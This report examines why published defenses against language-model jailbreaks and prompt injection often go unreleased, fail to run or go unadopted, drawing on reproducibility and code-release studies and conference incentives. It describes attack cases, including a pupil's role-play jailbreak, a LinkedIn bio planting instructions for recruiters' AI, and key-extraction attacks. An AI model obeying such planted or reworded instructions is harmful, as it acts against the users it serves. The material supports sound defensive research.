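# Why published safety defenses for language models often go unreleased and unused

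## What counts as a defense, a release and an adoption

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage should continue. The companies that build these models train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a weapon, but people keep finding ways around the refusals. In response, researchers develop defenses, which are published methods meant to prevent, detect or limit harmful or attacker-directed behavior by a language model. Most defenses appear as papers, with test results showing that the method blocks attacks that previously worked.

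A defense protects nobody until someone runs it. Few academic researchers operate a product with real users, so someone else has to adopt their method. Adoption can fail for simple reasons, such as unreleased code, or deeper ones, such as a better attack that defeats the method, and the remedy depends on which reasons are most common. If most defenses go unused because researchers don't release their code, conferences could fix much of the problem by requiring them to. That rule would change little if most defenses run too slowly or solve a problem that no product has, and researchers would then do better to pick other problems.

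### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give output that its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a company trains a model to help pupils with homework by giving hints and refusing to give finished answers. A pupil asks for the answer, gets a hint, and then asks the model to play a teacher reading the answer key aloud. The model gives the answer.

The pupil wanted the same thing both times and changed only the wording. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a definition of a successful attack. SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a term security researchers use for papers that organize and compare earlier work. The attacker starts with a request P that the model would refuse and transforms it into a new prompt, T(P). The attack succeeds if the model's response fulfills P. Whoever judges the attempt compares the response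 with P, not T(P), because the rewording may hide what the attacker wanted.

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for a user, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio to force recruitment spam* describes a harmless case. A software developer, tired of automated messages from recruiters, added a line to a LinkedIn profile telling any AI that read it to address the owner as "My Lord" and to write in the English of the year 900. The developer soon received a recruiter's message that opened with "My Lord Arthur" and continued in something like Old English, though the recruiter had not asked for either.

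People confuse "jailbreak" and "prompt injection", as the software developer and blogger Willison (2024) complained. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but was the victim in the LinkedIn case. The glossary of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "prompt injection" for any attack that exploits the way untrusted input is joined to a more trusted party's prompt. That includes attacks by the user, and the LinkedIn trick falls under the narrower term "indirect prompt injection". A count of prompt injection defenses may therefore include or exclude jailbreak defenses, depending on the definition used.

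### The main kinds of defense

Filters sit outside the model. An input filter checks a request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. Some filters apply fixed rules. Others use a guard model, a separate model that classifies inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe.

Changes to the prompt also don't alter the model. An application developer can add safety instructions to the system prompt, the fixed text that comes before the user's input, or put markers around outside material so that the model treats it as data rather than instructions.

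Safety training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers and refusals. In adversarial training, the developer also constructs attacks and trains the model to resist them.

Another group of defenses works on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Some alter the activations so that the model cannot easily continue a harmful answer. An activation probe is a small classifier that checks the activations for signs of an attack, without altering them or examining the text.

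Filtering training data is the earliest defense in a model's development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts, gives the example of virology papers, which could make a model more useful to someone planning to cause harm with biology. A developer who removes such material before training hopes the model will never learn to give that help.

Tamper-resistant methods aim to make it difficult for an attacker to remove a model's refusals through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and modify their trained parameters.

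Permission rules are for agents, models that act through tools such as an email account or a web browser. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes several designs. One labels each piece of information by its origin and blocks sensitive actions triggered by untrusted information. Another splits the agent in two, so that the planning part receives the user's request but no outside material.

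These kinds of defense would treat the LinkedIn profile differently. A filter would look for the planted line and remove it. Markers would label the profile as text for the recruiter's model to read, not obey. Permission rules would probably allow the message in Old English, because writing to that person was the agent's job, but they could stop a planted line from making the agent forward the recruiter's inbox to a stranger.

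Any way of sorting defenses is somewhat arbitrary. Xu and colleagues sort them by the stage at which they act, so they list circuit breakers, which work on a model's internal representations, under fine-tuning. Their distinction between black-box and white-box defenders is more useful for understanding adoption. A black-box defender has access only to a model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box defender can also change its parameters or observe its activations. A start-up that rents a model over the internet is a black-box defender. It can quickly install a filter, but it cannot retrain the model or read its activations unless the model's owner offers a way to do so. For several kinds of defense, then, the only possible adopters are a few large developers and whoever runs open-weight models.

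Borderline papers also need a rule. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted a paper as a defense if its main contribution was to prevent, detect, mitigate or certify against an attack, and put surveys, benchmarks and datasets in a separate category. Zhang classified papers with both an attack and a defense by their dominant contribution. This rule is workable, but a different one would change the denominator of every percentage based on it.

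### How researchers score a defense

The usual score for a defense is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that get the forbidden result. If 30 of 200 attempts succeed, the rate is 15 percent. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attack on a model with a guardrail (an external checkpoint such as a filter) succeeds only if the guardrail allows the exchange and the model still produces the harmful content. A poor filter can thus show a low attack success rate largely because the model behind it is well trained. *SoK* therefore also measures the share of attacks that the guardrail itself lets pass.

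A filter that blocks everything would score perfectly on both measures, so researchers also report the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a defense blocks or flags. They sometimes also report the extra delay, which is the average response time with the guardrail minus the average without it.

### Levels of release

An artifact is anything released with a paper that lets others use or check it, such as code, model weights, data or prompts. Some releases leave much more work to the next person than others do.

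| Level of release | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the paper | Rebuild the method from its description |
| Code only | Run the method after finding suitable data and training any model it needs |
| Code with data | Repeat the authors' training and tests, given enough computing power |
| Trained weights | Use the finished classifier or the defended model directly |
| Maintained package | Install it, report faults and expect repairs when other software changes |

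The ladder suits some defenses better than others. A defense that consists of one paragraph of safety instructions may not need a repository, since the paragraph can appear in the paper. But a guard model's behavior depends on its weights, so a reader who has only the code must collect the examples and train the model again.

A paper can link to a repository before its code has been released. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a paper on detecting jailbreaks, links to a public repository in its checklist but states that the code and scripts are not yet available there. Anyone who counts links would score that paper as open. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), a study of safety test sets, treats an empty repository like a missing one. It also separates repositories that hold runnable scripts from those whose code runs without any modification. The meaning of a release rate depends on which of these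 cases count as a release, and published rates do not all use the same definition. An official repository, supplied by the paper's own authors, also differs from someone else's reimplementation, which may depart from the original in ways nobody has checked.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer science, formalizes some of this by awarding badges to papers, and sysartifacts' *Badges* reproduces the wording. "Artifacts Available" requires a public archival repository and an identifier for the object. "Functional" is stricter and requires complete, documented material that a reviewer can use. Neither badge certifies that the paper's results are correct.

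### Reproduction and replication

Reproduction means getting a paper's results again with its own code and data. Replication is a stronger check that tests the paper's claim again with new code, data or models. For example, a researcher reproduces a guard model's result by downloading its weights, running them on the paper's prompts and getting the same error rate. To replicate the result, the researcher could train a new classifier from the paper's description and find that it protects a different model about as well.

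Older papers can confuse a reader because ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped "reproduced" and "replicated" to match usage in other sciences. ACM's current sense of "replicated" is rather strict, since it requires the second team to develop its artifacts completely independently.

A defense also needs an adaptive evaluation, in which testers play an attacker who knows how the defense works and adjusts to it. Even if a filter's results on a fixed list of old jailbreaks can be reproduced exactly, the filter can still fail against someone who has studied it.

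### Levels of adoption

Adoption is use of a defense by people other than its authors, and it too has levels. The weakest is citation, where another paper mentions the method, perhaps only in a list of related work or as an example of something that failed. At the next level, other researchers run the defense as a baseline for comparison with their own method. This requires working code or a time-consuming reimplementation, but researchers often include a baseline to show that their own method does better, and running it protects nobody outside the laboratory.

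A company may then test the defense on its own models and traffic. Outsiders seldom hear of such tests, especially when the company decides against using the defense. The last level is deployment, which means use in a product or service with real users. NIST's definition of the deployment stage includes a model built into a business application and one offered to the public through a programming interface. Public evidence of deployment comes mainly from what companies choose to publish, such as system cards, which are developers' reports on a model's testing, risks and safeguards.

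A company that publishes a defense and uses it in its own product is a borderline case of adoption, because the defense is deployed but nobody else has adopted it. Such cases show that published methods can work in products, but they are poor evidence about what happens to methods from researchers who have no product.

### The chain from paper to deployment

The route from a paper to a working safeguard can be laid out as a chain of six conditions:

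1. The authors release the artifacts.
2. The code runs for someone else.
3. The defense survives testing by outsiders.
4. A service can afford to run it.
5. It fits the product, including the product's users and the model behind it.
6. A company chooses it over the alternatives, including doing nothing.

The share of defenses that meets all six is a product:

share passing all six = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄ × s₅ × s₆

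Here s₁ is the share of published defenses that are released, s₂ is the share of released defenses whose code runs, s₃ is the share of running defenses that hold up under outside testing, and so on. Modest losses compound, so if 70 percent passed at every stage (an invented figure), about 12 defenses in 100 would reach the end. If every defense were released, the total would rise only to about 17, assuming that the newly released defenses did as well at later stages as the others.

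Each share has to be calculated only among the defenses that passed the earlier stages. Suppose 60 percent of defenses have public code and 50 percent would withstand a good attack. Multiplying gives 30 percent with both properties, but that is correct only if the two are unrelated. The true figure could be as high as 50 percent if every sturdy defense has public code, or as low as 10 percent if most sturdy defenses are kept private. Real figures also come from different collections of papers. Outside testers tend to pick well-known defenses whose code they can get, so the survival rate among those tested may not hold for the rest.

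The order of the stages also affects where a loss is counted. A defense that has no published code and would also have been far too slow to use counts as a loss at release, because release comes first. Publishing the code would only move the loss to a later stage. A large drop at one stage therefore does not show that fixing that stage would put many more defenses into use.

The chain also omits some routes to adoption. A company's engineers can read a paper and rebuild the idea without using its repository, and they may prefer to, since they have to fit it to their own systems anyway. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that proprietary developers frequently adopt techniques and risk mitigation practices that others developed on open-weight models. They give no count, but if the statement is even roughly right, a missing repository makes adoption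 harder without preventing it. Not every deployed safeguard has to withstand outside testing on its own, either. Developers combine several imperfect defenses in the hope that one catches what another misses, so they may still use a method that is too weak to rely on by itself.

Companies can also deploy a defense secretly. Zhang notes that they have good reasons to protect their models and little incentive to describe how they do it, so a defense can be in daily use without appearing in the academic literature. Calling such a defense "unused" would be false, and an outsider could say only that there is no public evidence of use. An outsider can also wrongly conclude that a company adopted a published defense. When a product's filter resembles one in an earlier paper, the company may have taken the idea from the paper, or its engineers may have thought of it themselves. Without a citation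 or a statement from the company, an outsider usually cannot tell which.

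## How many papers release code, and how much of it runs

Public code and working code are the easiest conditions in the chain for an outsider to check, because anyone can see whether a repository is public and anyone with a suitable computer can try to run it. Yet no one seems to have published a count of how many language model defenses meet either condition. The available figures cover papers on language model safety in general, machine learning papers at security conferences, defenses for image classifiers, and AI research as a whole. These figures make it plausible that about half of defense papers lack public code and that much of the released code needs hours of repair, but none measures either share directly.

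### Code release in language model safety

The closest figure comes from *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, which compares safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for models or defenses, with other papers on the same subjects. It covers 31 benchmark papers and 382 others from between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and November 1, 2024. The researchers looked for each paper's official repository on Papers with Code, a website that links papers to their code, then removed empty repositories and wrong matches by hand. This left repositories for 168 of the 382 other papers (44 percent) and 27 of the 31 benchmark papers (87 percent).

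The 44 percent release rate covers all 382 papers, which include both attacks and defenses, and the researchers did not report separate rates. They classified 246 of the papers as being about jailbreaks, 33 about prompt injection and 103 about hallucination, which is a model's tendency to produce false statements that sound right. Hallucination usually involves no attacker, so most of those 103 papers probably don't belong in a count of defenses.

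The share of defenses with public code could be very different from the share for all 382 papers. Suppose that half of the papers, or 191, were defenses (an invented figure). Their share would be 25 percent if they accounted for 48 of the 168 repositories, and 63 percent if they accounted for 120.

The team took the 382 papers from four GitHub lists on which volunteers collect language model safety research. They had first tried academic search engines, but a search for hallucination alone returned about 37,100 results, most of them irrelevant. The GitHub lists probably favor well-known work, and if well-known papers release code more often than obscure ones, 44 percent is too high for the field. The figure could also be too low, because Papers with Code may lack links to repositories that authors put up late. The team checked 198 pairs of papers and repositories and found only three mistakes,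 but this check could not detect missing links.

The 87 percent figure for benchmarks is a poor guide to defenses. A benchmark is nearly useless without its test questions, so its creators have to publish something, while researchers can support a defense with just a table of results.

### How much of the released code runs

The *Benchmark of Benchmarks* team ran only the benchmarks, so nobody knows how many of the other 168 repositories work. Two doctoral researchers independently followed each benchmark's instructions on a server with four high-end graphics processors, with a four-hour limit, and kept the better of their two results. The paper's abstract gives 39 percent as the share of repositories that ran without modification, but the denominator is all 31 benchmark papers, including those with no public repository and those that released only data. The shares for each subject imply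 that 24 benchmarks had code. Of those, 12 (half) ran as supplied, and 21 (nearly nine in ten) ran once any necessary repairs were made.

The testers already knew the field, but getting an example script to finish still took them about two hours on average. Most of the faults were routine, such as mismatched software library versions or file paths that did not exist on the testers' machine. One common fault came from OpenAI's library for calling its models, which changed its commands in version 1.0. Of the 27 benchmark repositories, 21 used this library. Four of those relied on the old commands without stating which version they needed, and two mixed old and new commands, so no single version would work.

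One tester repaired such code by rewriting the calls according to OpenAI's migration guide, while the other wrote wrappers or altered the library itself. Both got the code running, but they were no longer running quite the same test. If a defense needed a similar repair and then performed badly, either the method or the repair might be at fault.

*Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, an older and larger study published in 2023 by Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, found code in much worse condition. It examined 744 papers that used machine learning, all from four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. Their subjects ranged from malware detection to password guessing, so the study is useful as history but doesn't count language model defenses. The team looked for links in the papers, searched the web for titles and checked authors' websites, and found code for 298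 papers, or 40 percent. For about 1 percent of the papers, the code was only promised or the linked repository was empty, in some cases years after publication.

The researchers then tried to run all 298 artifacts, with at most one hour of setup and debugging for each. They could not get 56 percent to run. Combining the two stages gives

share of papers with running code = 0.40 × 0.44 ≈ 0.18

or about 18 papers in 100. The multiplication is sound here because the 44 percent is a share of the same artifacts that make up the 40 percent.

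Even that figure overstates how much of the code is useful, because a program can run without showing anything about the paper. One artifact was supposed to demonstrate a faster system but only printed "DONE!". Many others lacked a file or setting needed to produce the results. Only 20 percent of the artifacts gave a result within 5 percent of the published number, which works out to 8 papers in 100 (0.40 × 0.20). Part of the shortfall came from the study's limits, since the team stopped training any model after ten hours, but more time would not have fixed all of it. One repository contained more than 70 files and no instructions, and its main program did nothing because the code was commented out.

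Only 17 percent of the artifacts included a trained model, which is what someone adopting a guard model or an activation probe would need most.

### Why 211 of 1,652 is not a release rate

One of these studies covers only defenses, though they protect image classifiers rather than language models. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether AI agents could break published defenses against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. They needed as many working defenses as they could find.

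The researchers began with almost all of the 612,495 papers uploaded to the preprint server arXiv in ten years. A simple text classifier cut these to just over 10,000 papers that might concern adversarial attacks. The language model GPT-4o then picked out 1,652 that might describe a defense. They dropped papers with no link to code and went through the rest by hand, which left 211. They tried to run all 211 and succeeded with 46.

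Dividing 211 by 1,652 gives 13 percent, but this understates the release rate because the denominator is too large and the numerator too small. The team told GPT-4o, in effect, to include doubtful cases, so many of the 1,652 papers were not defenses. The 211 also leave out some defenses with code. Dozens of papers propose slight variants of adversarial training, and the team kept only one or a few because an attack that beats one variant would probably beat the others. Suppose that half of the 1,652 papers were real defenses and that the team discarded two near-duplicates with code for every defense it kept. Then 633 of 826 defenses, or 77 percent, would have had public code. Those proportions are invented, but the published counts don't rule them out.

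In the last step of the selection, Carlini and colleagues got 46 of 211 distinct defenses with public code (22 percent) to run after a few hours of work. They stress that they are not accusing the other papers of errors. Often they couldn't assemble the right set of old software or find instructions for training the model.

| Study | Code that researchers tried to run | Time limit for each | Share that ran |
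|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmark of Benchmarks* | 24 language model safety benchmarks, 2022–2024 | 4 hours | 88 percent (50 percent unmodified) |
| Olszewski and colleagues | 298 machine learning artifacts from security conferences, 2013–2022 | 1 hour | 44 percent (28 percent unmodified) |
| Carlini and colleagues | 211 image-classifier defenses from ten years of papers | "A few hours" | 22 percent |

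The time limit can't explain these differences, since the lowest rate came from a team that allowed more than an hour. Age probably explains more. The benchmarks were at most about two years old at the end of the collection period, while some of the image defenses depended on software versions that had long been out of use. The type of artifact must matter as well, because researchers build benchmarks for other people to run but often write defense code only to produce the results in one paper.

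For language model papers, the share of released code that runs has to be borrowed from elsewhere. Multiplying the 44 percent release rate by the three running rates gives about 39, 19 and 10 percent. These are rough guesses, because the running rates weren't measured on the same papers as the release rate. Code for recent defenses should run more often than ten-year-old image code and less often than benchmark code, so the share of defense papers with code that an outsider can run is probably somewhere in the middle of that range.

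### AI research at large

The rest of AI research has quickly become more open, and safety papers might look less open by comparison. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to label 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024, and checked a random sample of 160 by hand. Among papers with experiments, the share with open code rose from 13 to 69 percent, and the share with both open code and open data rose from 11 to 64 percent.

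The gap between 69 percent and the 44 percent for language model safety is large, but part of it may come from how the two teams chose papers and counted code releases. Coakley and colleagues recorded whether a paper's text reported open code, while *Benchmark of Benchmarks* required a non-empty official repository. The 382 safety papers also included some that no conference had accepted, whereas all 56,800 papers in the larger study had passed review. Safety researchers may well share less code, perhaps because they worry about helping attackers, but these two numbers aren't enough to show it.

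Coakley and colleagues also estimated how many papers an outsider could reproduce, and got 28 percent for 2014 and 64 percent for 2024. They did not run any code for this. They took two success rates from an earlier study, 86 percent for papers with code and data and 33 percent for papers with data only, and applied them to each year's papers. For 2024 the calculation is

0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64

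where 0.27 is the share of papers with open data but no open code. The remaining 9 percent used private data and count as zero.

The rise in sharing is well supported, but the level of reproducibility is not, because it depends on an 86 percent figure drawn from only seven studies. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce 30 highly cited AI studies but had to drop eight that needed data or hardware they could not obtain. Seven of the remaining 22 had shared both code and data, and the team fully or partly reproduced six of those. By the method that Coakley and colleagues use for their own margins of error, six out of seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 49 and 97 percent. At 49 percent, the reproducibility estimate for 2024 would drop from 64 to about 40 percent.

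Three projects have since examined recent papers directly, mostly using AI agents, and their results are much less encouraging. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues randomly sampled 100 papers with experiments from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, and could retrieve code for 87. An AI agent then compared each paper with its repository, and found code for every result it traced in only 8 of the 100 papers. The agent may have overlooked some code, but when eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of the problems it reported, they judged only 1.7 percent incorrect. Most of the problems were missing code or differences between what the paper described and what the code did.

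SAI, a company that reviews research, went further and ran experiments from the 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026, another leading machine learning conference. These were the top 0.7 percent of submissions. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news report, 104 of them had open code. SAI reproduced more than 40 percent of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80 percent in only eight. The news report gives these counts out of 105 completed reproductions, while 程's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026) gives them out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. With either total, SAI reproduced more than 80 percent of the claims in fewer than 9 percent of papers.

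程 also describes some of the failures. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77 percent of a model's parameters, but the released model had 6.31 percent of them trained. Another paper contained a table of scores from a judge model that appeared nowhere in the code.

The largest effort was a public contest in July and August 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and the research site AlphaXiv invited people to reproduce ICML papers with coding agents. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants covered 2,226 papers. An automated judge accepted at least one claim in 51 percent of the papers and found 266 papers, or 12 percent, fully reproduced. Someone contested or seemed to disprove at least one claim in 23 percent of the papers, though later review showed that some of the apparent disproofs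 were wrong. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

That 12 percent does not measure the share of papers with good code. Participants chose their own papers and competed for prizes, according to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026). The instructions in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* also required agents to attempt a paper that had no code, by rebuilding the method from its description, so an attempt could succeed without any released code. An attempt could also fail only because the participant ran out of computing power. Still, missing artifacts and small-scale tests accounted for many of the inconclusive cases.

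Researchers can sometimes rebuild a method from its published description. Coakley and colleagues cite a study in which Raff reproduced 63.4 percent of 255 papers by writing the algorithms from scratch.

### Working code and a different model

A defense's code can run without errors and still give a different result, because the result also depends on the model that the defense protects. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) checked for this pitfall and eight others in 72 papers from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. A little over half study the security or safety of language models, and the rest use language models for jobs such as finding bugs in software. Two reviewers read each paper and found at least one pitfall in all 72. The papers discussed only 15.7 percent of the pitfalls that the reviewers found.

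The most common pitfall, found in 53 papers (73.6 percent), was describing the model too vaguely for a reader to tell exactly which one the experiments had used. None of those papers mentioned the problem. A name like "GPT-4" covers several versions that the developer released at different times. The name of an open-weight model can also be ambiguous, since people often compress these models by storing each parameter with less precision.

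Evertz and colleagues tested how much the choice of model snapshot matters by rebuilding a published hate speech detector whose paper named GPT-4 but not the snapshot. The detector caught 82 percent of the hateful posts with one snapshot and 41 percent with another. A company that tried it with the second snapshot could reasonably conclude that the method didn't work.

They also measured how well various models resist attacks by giving each one a secret key, instructing it not to reveal the key, and making 1,000 attempts to extract it with 16 kinds of attack. The attack success rate was 4.6 percent for one snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1 percent for another. For one distribution of CodeLlama 7B, a small open-weight model, it was 14 percent with 8 bits per parameter and 70 percent with 2 bits. These models are old, but the lesson still applies to defense papers. If a paper reports that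 a defense cut the attack success rate from 16 to 5 percent without specifying the exact model snapshot, a change of snapshot could account for the whole improvement.

Evertz and colleagues also found that 47 percent of the papers extended their conclusions, at least in part, to models outside their experiments. This is risky for defenses because a potential adopter almost always has a different model from the one in the paper.

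Four of the papers in SAI's audit depended on models that are no longer online, so nobody can repeat those experiments, however carefully they were reported. The Hugging Face contest let participants substitute a similar open model when the original model was not the paper's contribution. That is sensible for many subjects, but for a defense it turns a reproduction into a replication, and a failure might only show that the method doesn't carry over to the substitute.

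### Runnable code and citations

Authors have a reason to provide working code if other researchers prefer papers that include it, and *Benchmark of Benchmarks* offers some evidence that other researchers do. It measured each benchmark's citations per day since release, excluding self-citations. Benchmarks with runnable code were cited significantly more often than those with no accessible code (p = 0.004), as were benchmarks whose code ran without modification (p = 0.005). The difference was not significant for benchmarks whose code needed repair.

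The researchers scored each repository with standard tools that look for errors, bad style and excessive complexity, and none of the scores correlated significantly with citations. Similarly, when Gundersen and colleagues reproduced papers, they found that shared code helped about as much when it was poorly documented or partly missing as when it was well documented.

The citation study covers 31 benchmarks and found only correlations, so it doesn't show that fixing a repository brings citations. Citations per day also rose strongly with the fame of a benchmark's best-known author (a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match). Popularity could also lead to fixes, because a popular benchmark has many users who report faults, which gives its creators a reason to fix them.

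Another problem with applying the result to defenses is that people may cite a defense because they broke it, whereas they cite a benchmark mostly because they used it or considered using it. Working code makes a defense easier to break, so a defense with runnable code could receive many citations without protecting anyone.

The same team surveyed 42 researchers with experience in language model safety. Of these, 36 were content with code that runs after some debugging, and 32 usually spend less than two hours deciding whether a repository is usable. The benchmarks took about two hours on average to get running, which is already as long as most of these researchers would usually spend. An engineer choosing between several defenses for a product may well give up sooner.

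### What a census of defenses would need

A proper count would start with a list of defense papers chosen regardless of fame or public code. Curated lists favor well-known papers, and searches limited to papers with code links miss those without code. The method in *AutoAdvExBench*, stopped before the code filter, is a good start. Papers would be collected broadly, a language model would discard the clearly irrelevant ones, and people would read a random sample of the rest. The readers would need a fixed rule for papers that contain both an attack and a defense, such as Zhang's rule of classifying them by their dominant contribution. They should keep near-duplicates, because ten similar defenses with no code are still ten papers that nobody can easily use.

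A random sample of 200 defenses would be enough to estimate the release rate to within about 7 percentage points, if the rate is near 44 percent. About 88 of those defenses would have code, enough to estimate the share that runs to within about 10 points. Comparing filters with training methods or permission rules would take more papers.

For each defense, someone would open the link and record whether it leads to code, data, trained weights, or only a promise to release them. The link would be worth checking at publication and again a year later, since some authors release late and some repositories disappear. A defense that consists of a short prompt printed in the paper should count as released.

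Testers would then run the code and note whether it worked as supplied, after one hour of work, and after four hours. Reporting all three results would allow comparison with earlier studies. Testers would also record the exact model version and whether the output came within a stated distance of the paper's numbers. They should record a model that is no longer available as a separate outcome, because the code itself may be fine.

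Checking whether code runs is practical. The *Benchmark of Benchmarks* team spent a little over 220 hours on 27 repositories, with two people trying each one. At that rate, checking 88 defenses would take about 700 hours, or four months of full-time work for one person. Full reproduction is much more expensive. SAI's median cost was about $8,900 per paper, as 机器之心 reports, and 17 papers cost more than $100,000 each. A census could run all the code and attempt full reproduction only for a random subset.

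Public problem reports could supply some of the evidence with less work. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses reports filed on GitHub to find out what blocks reproduction, and covers 1,149 recent machine learning papers. However, these reports exist only where somebody tried the code, so a repository without any may be flawless or may never have had a user.

A census would be most useful if it followed the same defenses through every stage. Once researchers found that a defense's code runs, they could attack the defense, measure the delay it adds, and read the papers that cite it to see which ones used it. Each later share would then have the right denominator, and nobody would have to multiply a release rate from one field by a running rate from another.

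## What academic publishing rewards

The work of cleaning up, documenting and maintaining a defense's code often falls to a researcher whose career depends on publishing papers, and time spent on code delays the next paper. Conference rules partly determine what the researcher gets in return, and most of them reward a convincing paper far more than a defense that other people can use.

### Submission

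To get a paper into a conference, an author has to persuade reviewers that the idea is new and the results are sound. Code could help show that the results are sound, but the big machine learning conferences don't require it. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) compares their rules. NeurIPS, ICLR and the computer vision conferences CVPR and ICCV encourage authors to submit code but don't require reviewers to read it. ICML counts easy availability of code in its decisions, but lets each reviewer choose whether to open the supplementary material. Reviewers who look at code mostly browse it for details missing from the paper.

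Conferences ask for reproducibility mainly through checklists. At NeurIPS, authors state whether they have disclosed their training details, error bars and computing resources. Keita and Homan (2026) object in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* that authors report on themselves and nobody verifies their answers. At NeurIPS 2024, researchers tested a language model assistant that compared authors' answers with the text of their papers. Such an assistant can detect missing error bars, but it can't verify that reported ones came from real runs. A checklist may still prompt honest authors to describe their experiments better, which helps anyone rebuilding a defense from the paper.

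Promising to release code can help an author almost as much as releasing it. Hicsonmez and colleagues note that reviewers sometimes give credit for a promise, and nobody checks later whether the author kept it. They say it is easy to find repositories for papers at these conferences where a "code coming soon" notice has been up for a year or more.

Peer review can also give authors a reason to make their methods more complicated than necessary. The same researchers say from experience that simple methods have become hard to publish, even when they beat the alternatives, because reviewers complain of a lack of technical novelty. If defenses become more complicated as a result, that discourages adoption, since a company has to run and maintain every extra component.

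### Acceptance

After a conference accepts a paper, the authors can often submit their code for artifact evaluation, in which volunteers examine it and award badges like the ACM's. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (Rani, 2026), the practice began as a voluntary process at a software engineering conference in 2011. Most leading security conferences now offer it.

At most venues, authors can skip artifact evaluation without penalty. Keita and Homan add that it usually happens too late to affect whether the conference accepts the paper. By then, the author already has the main reward, a publication, and would be working for a badge. D'Elia, Doudali and colleagues, who have chaired several committees, report in *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys* that procedures also differ between conferences, and even between years of the same conference.

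The main exception is USENIX Security, one of the four leading security conferences. It adopted artifact sharing by default for 2025, according to secartifacts' *Artifact Evaluation*. For 2026, USENIX made acceptance conditional on a check that the artifacts are available. Authors must provide them with the original submission and then put them in a permanent archive, and GitHub doesn't qualify. Authors who can't share something must explain why when they submit. If the reviewers aren't convinced, the authors must share it or the paper won't be accepted.

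Even there, an author could meet every requirement for publication with a repository that doesn't run, because the tests of function and reproducibility are optional. In the second round of 2026, authors had to submit final papers by June 11 and code for those tests by June 18.

### After publication

Releasing artifacts seems to bring a paper more citations. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that papers with public code had more than twice as many citations on average as those without. Part of that gap may exist because stronger research groups share more. *Research artifacts and citations in computer systems papers* tried to account for such differences, and the citation gap it measured shrank from about 75 percent to about 34 percent.

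Citations alone may not be enough to persuade researchers to share their work. In *Cybersecurity Research Datasets*, Zheng, Robbins and colleagues examined 965 security papers from 2012 to 2016 and found that papers whose authors shared new datasets earned more citations. Yet researchers shared only 20 percent of the datasets they created, and the rate didn't rise during those years.

Academic publishing rewards maintenance even less. These citation studies compare papers with and without shared artifacts, so they don't show that an author gains anything by keeping old code working. Maintaining a language model defense can take considerable work, because software libraries change and developers withdraw the models it was tested on. Fixing such problems rarely produces a new paper. In *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research*, Cranor, Hazelwood and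 colleagues (2024) warn that researchers who take more care can look less productive to anyone who only counts publications. They ask the people who decide on tenure and promotion to reward responsible work, including service as a reproducibility reviewer.

Even code that once passed the strictest check can be hard to use later. In *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) tried 97 artifacts from two security conferences, each with a badge certifying that evaluators had used it to reproduce the paper's main claims. About 12 percent were missing or lacked key parts. Of the rest, 27 percent needed resources that may be hard to obtain and 22 percent didn't run within an hour. The team could reuse the remaining 43 artifacts, or 44 percent of the original 97. A company adopting a defense would also have to change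 the code and apply it to new data. Mirkovic explains in ISI's *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* that either can be harder still.

### Why authors withhold code

No one seems to have surveyed defense authors about why they keep their code private. The available evidence comes from conference rules, which show the excuses organizers accept, and from researchers' accounts of their own field. Neither shows how common each reason is.

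| Reason | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An employer refuses or restricts release | USENIX accepts licensing limits and non-disclosure agreements; Hicsonmez and colleagues report company refusals from experience | Documented |
| Test data could cause harm | USENIX accepts ethical concerns, with zero-day exploits (attacks on unpatched flaws) as an example | Documented in security research, conjecture for jailbreak prompts |
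| The code is unfinished or its developer has left | Hicsonmez and colleagues report both from experience | Documented by first-hand accounts only |
| A company wants to slow its competitors | Hicsonmez and colleagues report it from experience | Documented by first-hand accounts only |
| An academic group wants a lead over rival groups | No direct evidence | Conjecture |
| Public code would make the defense easier to break | No direct evidence | Conjecture |

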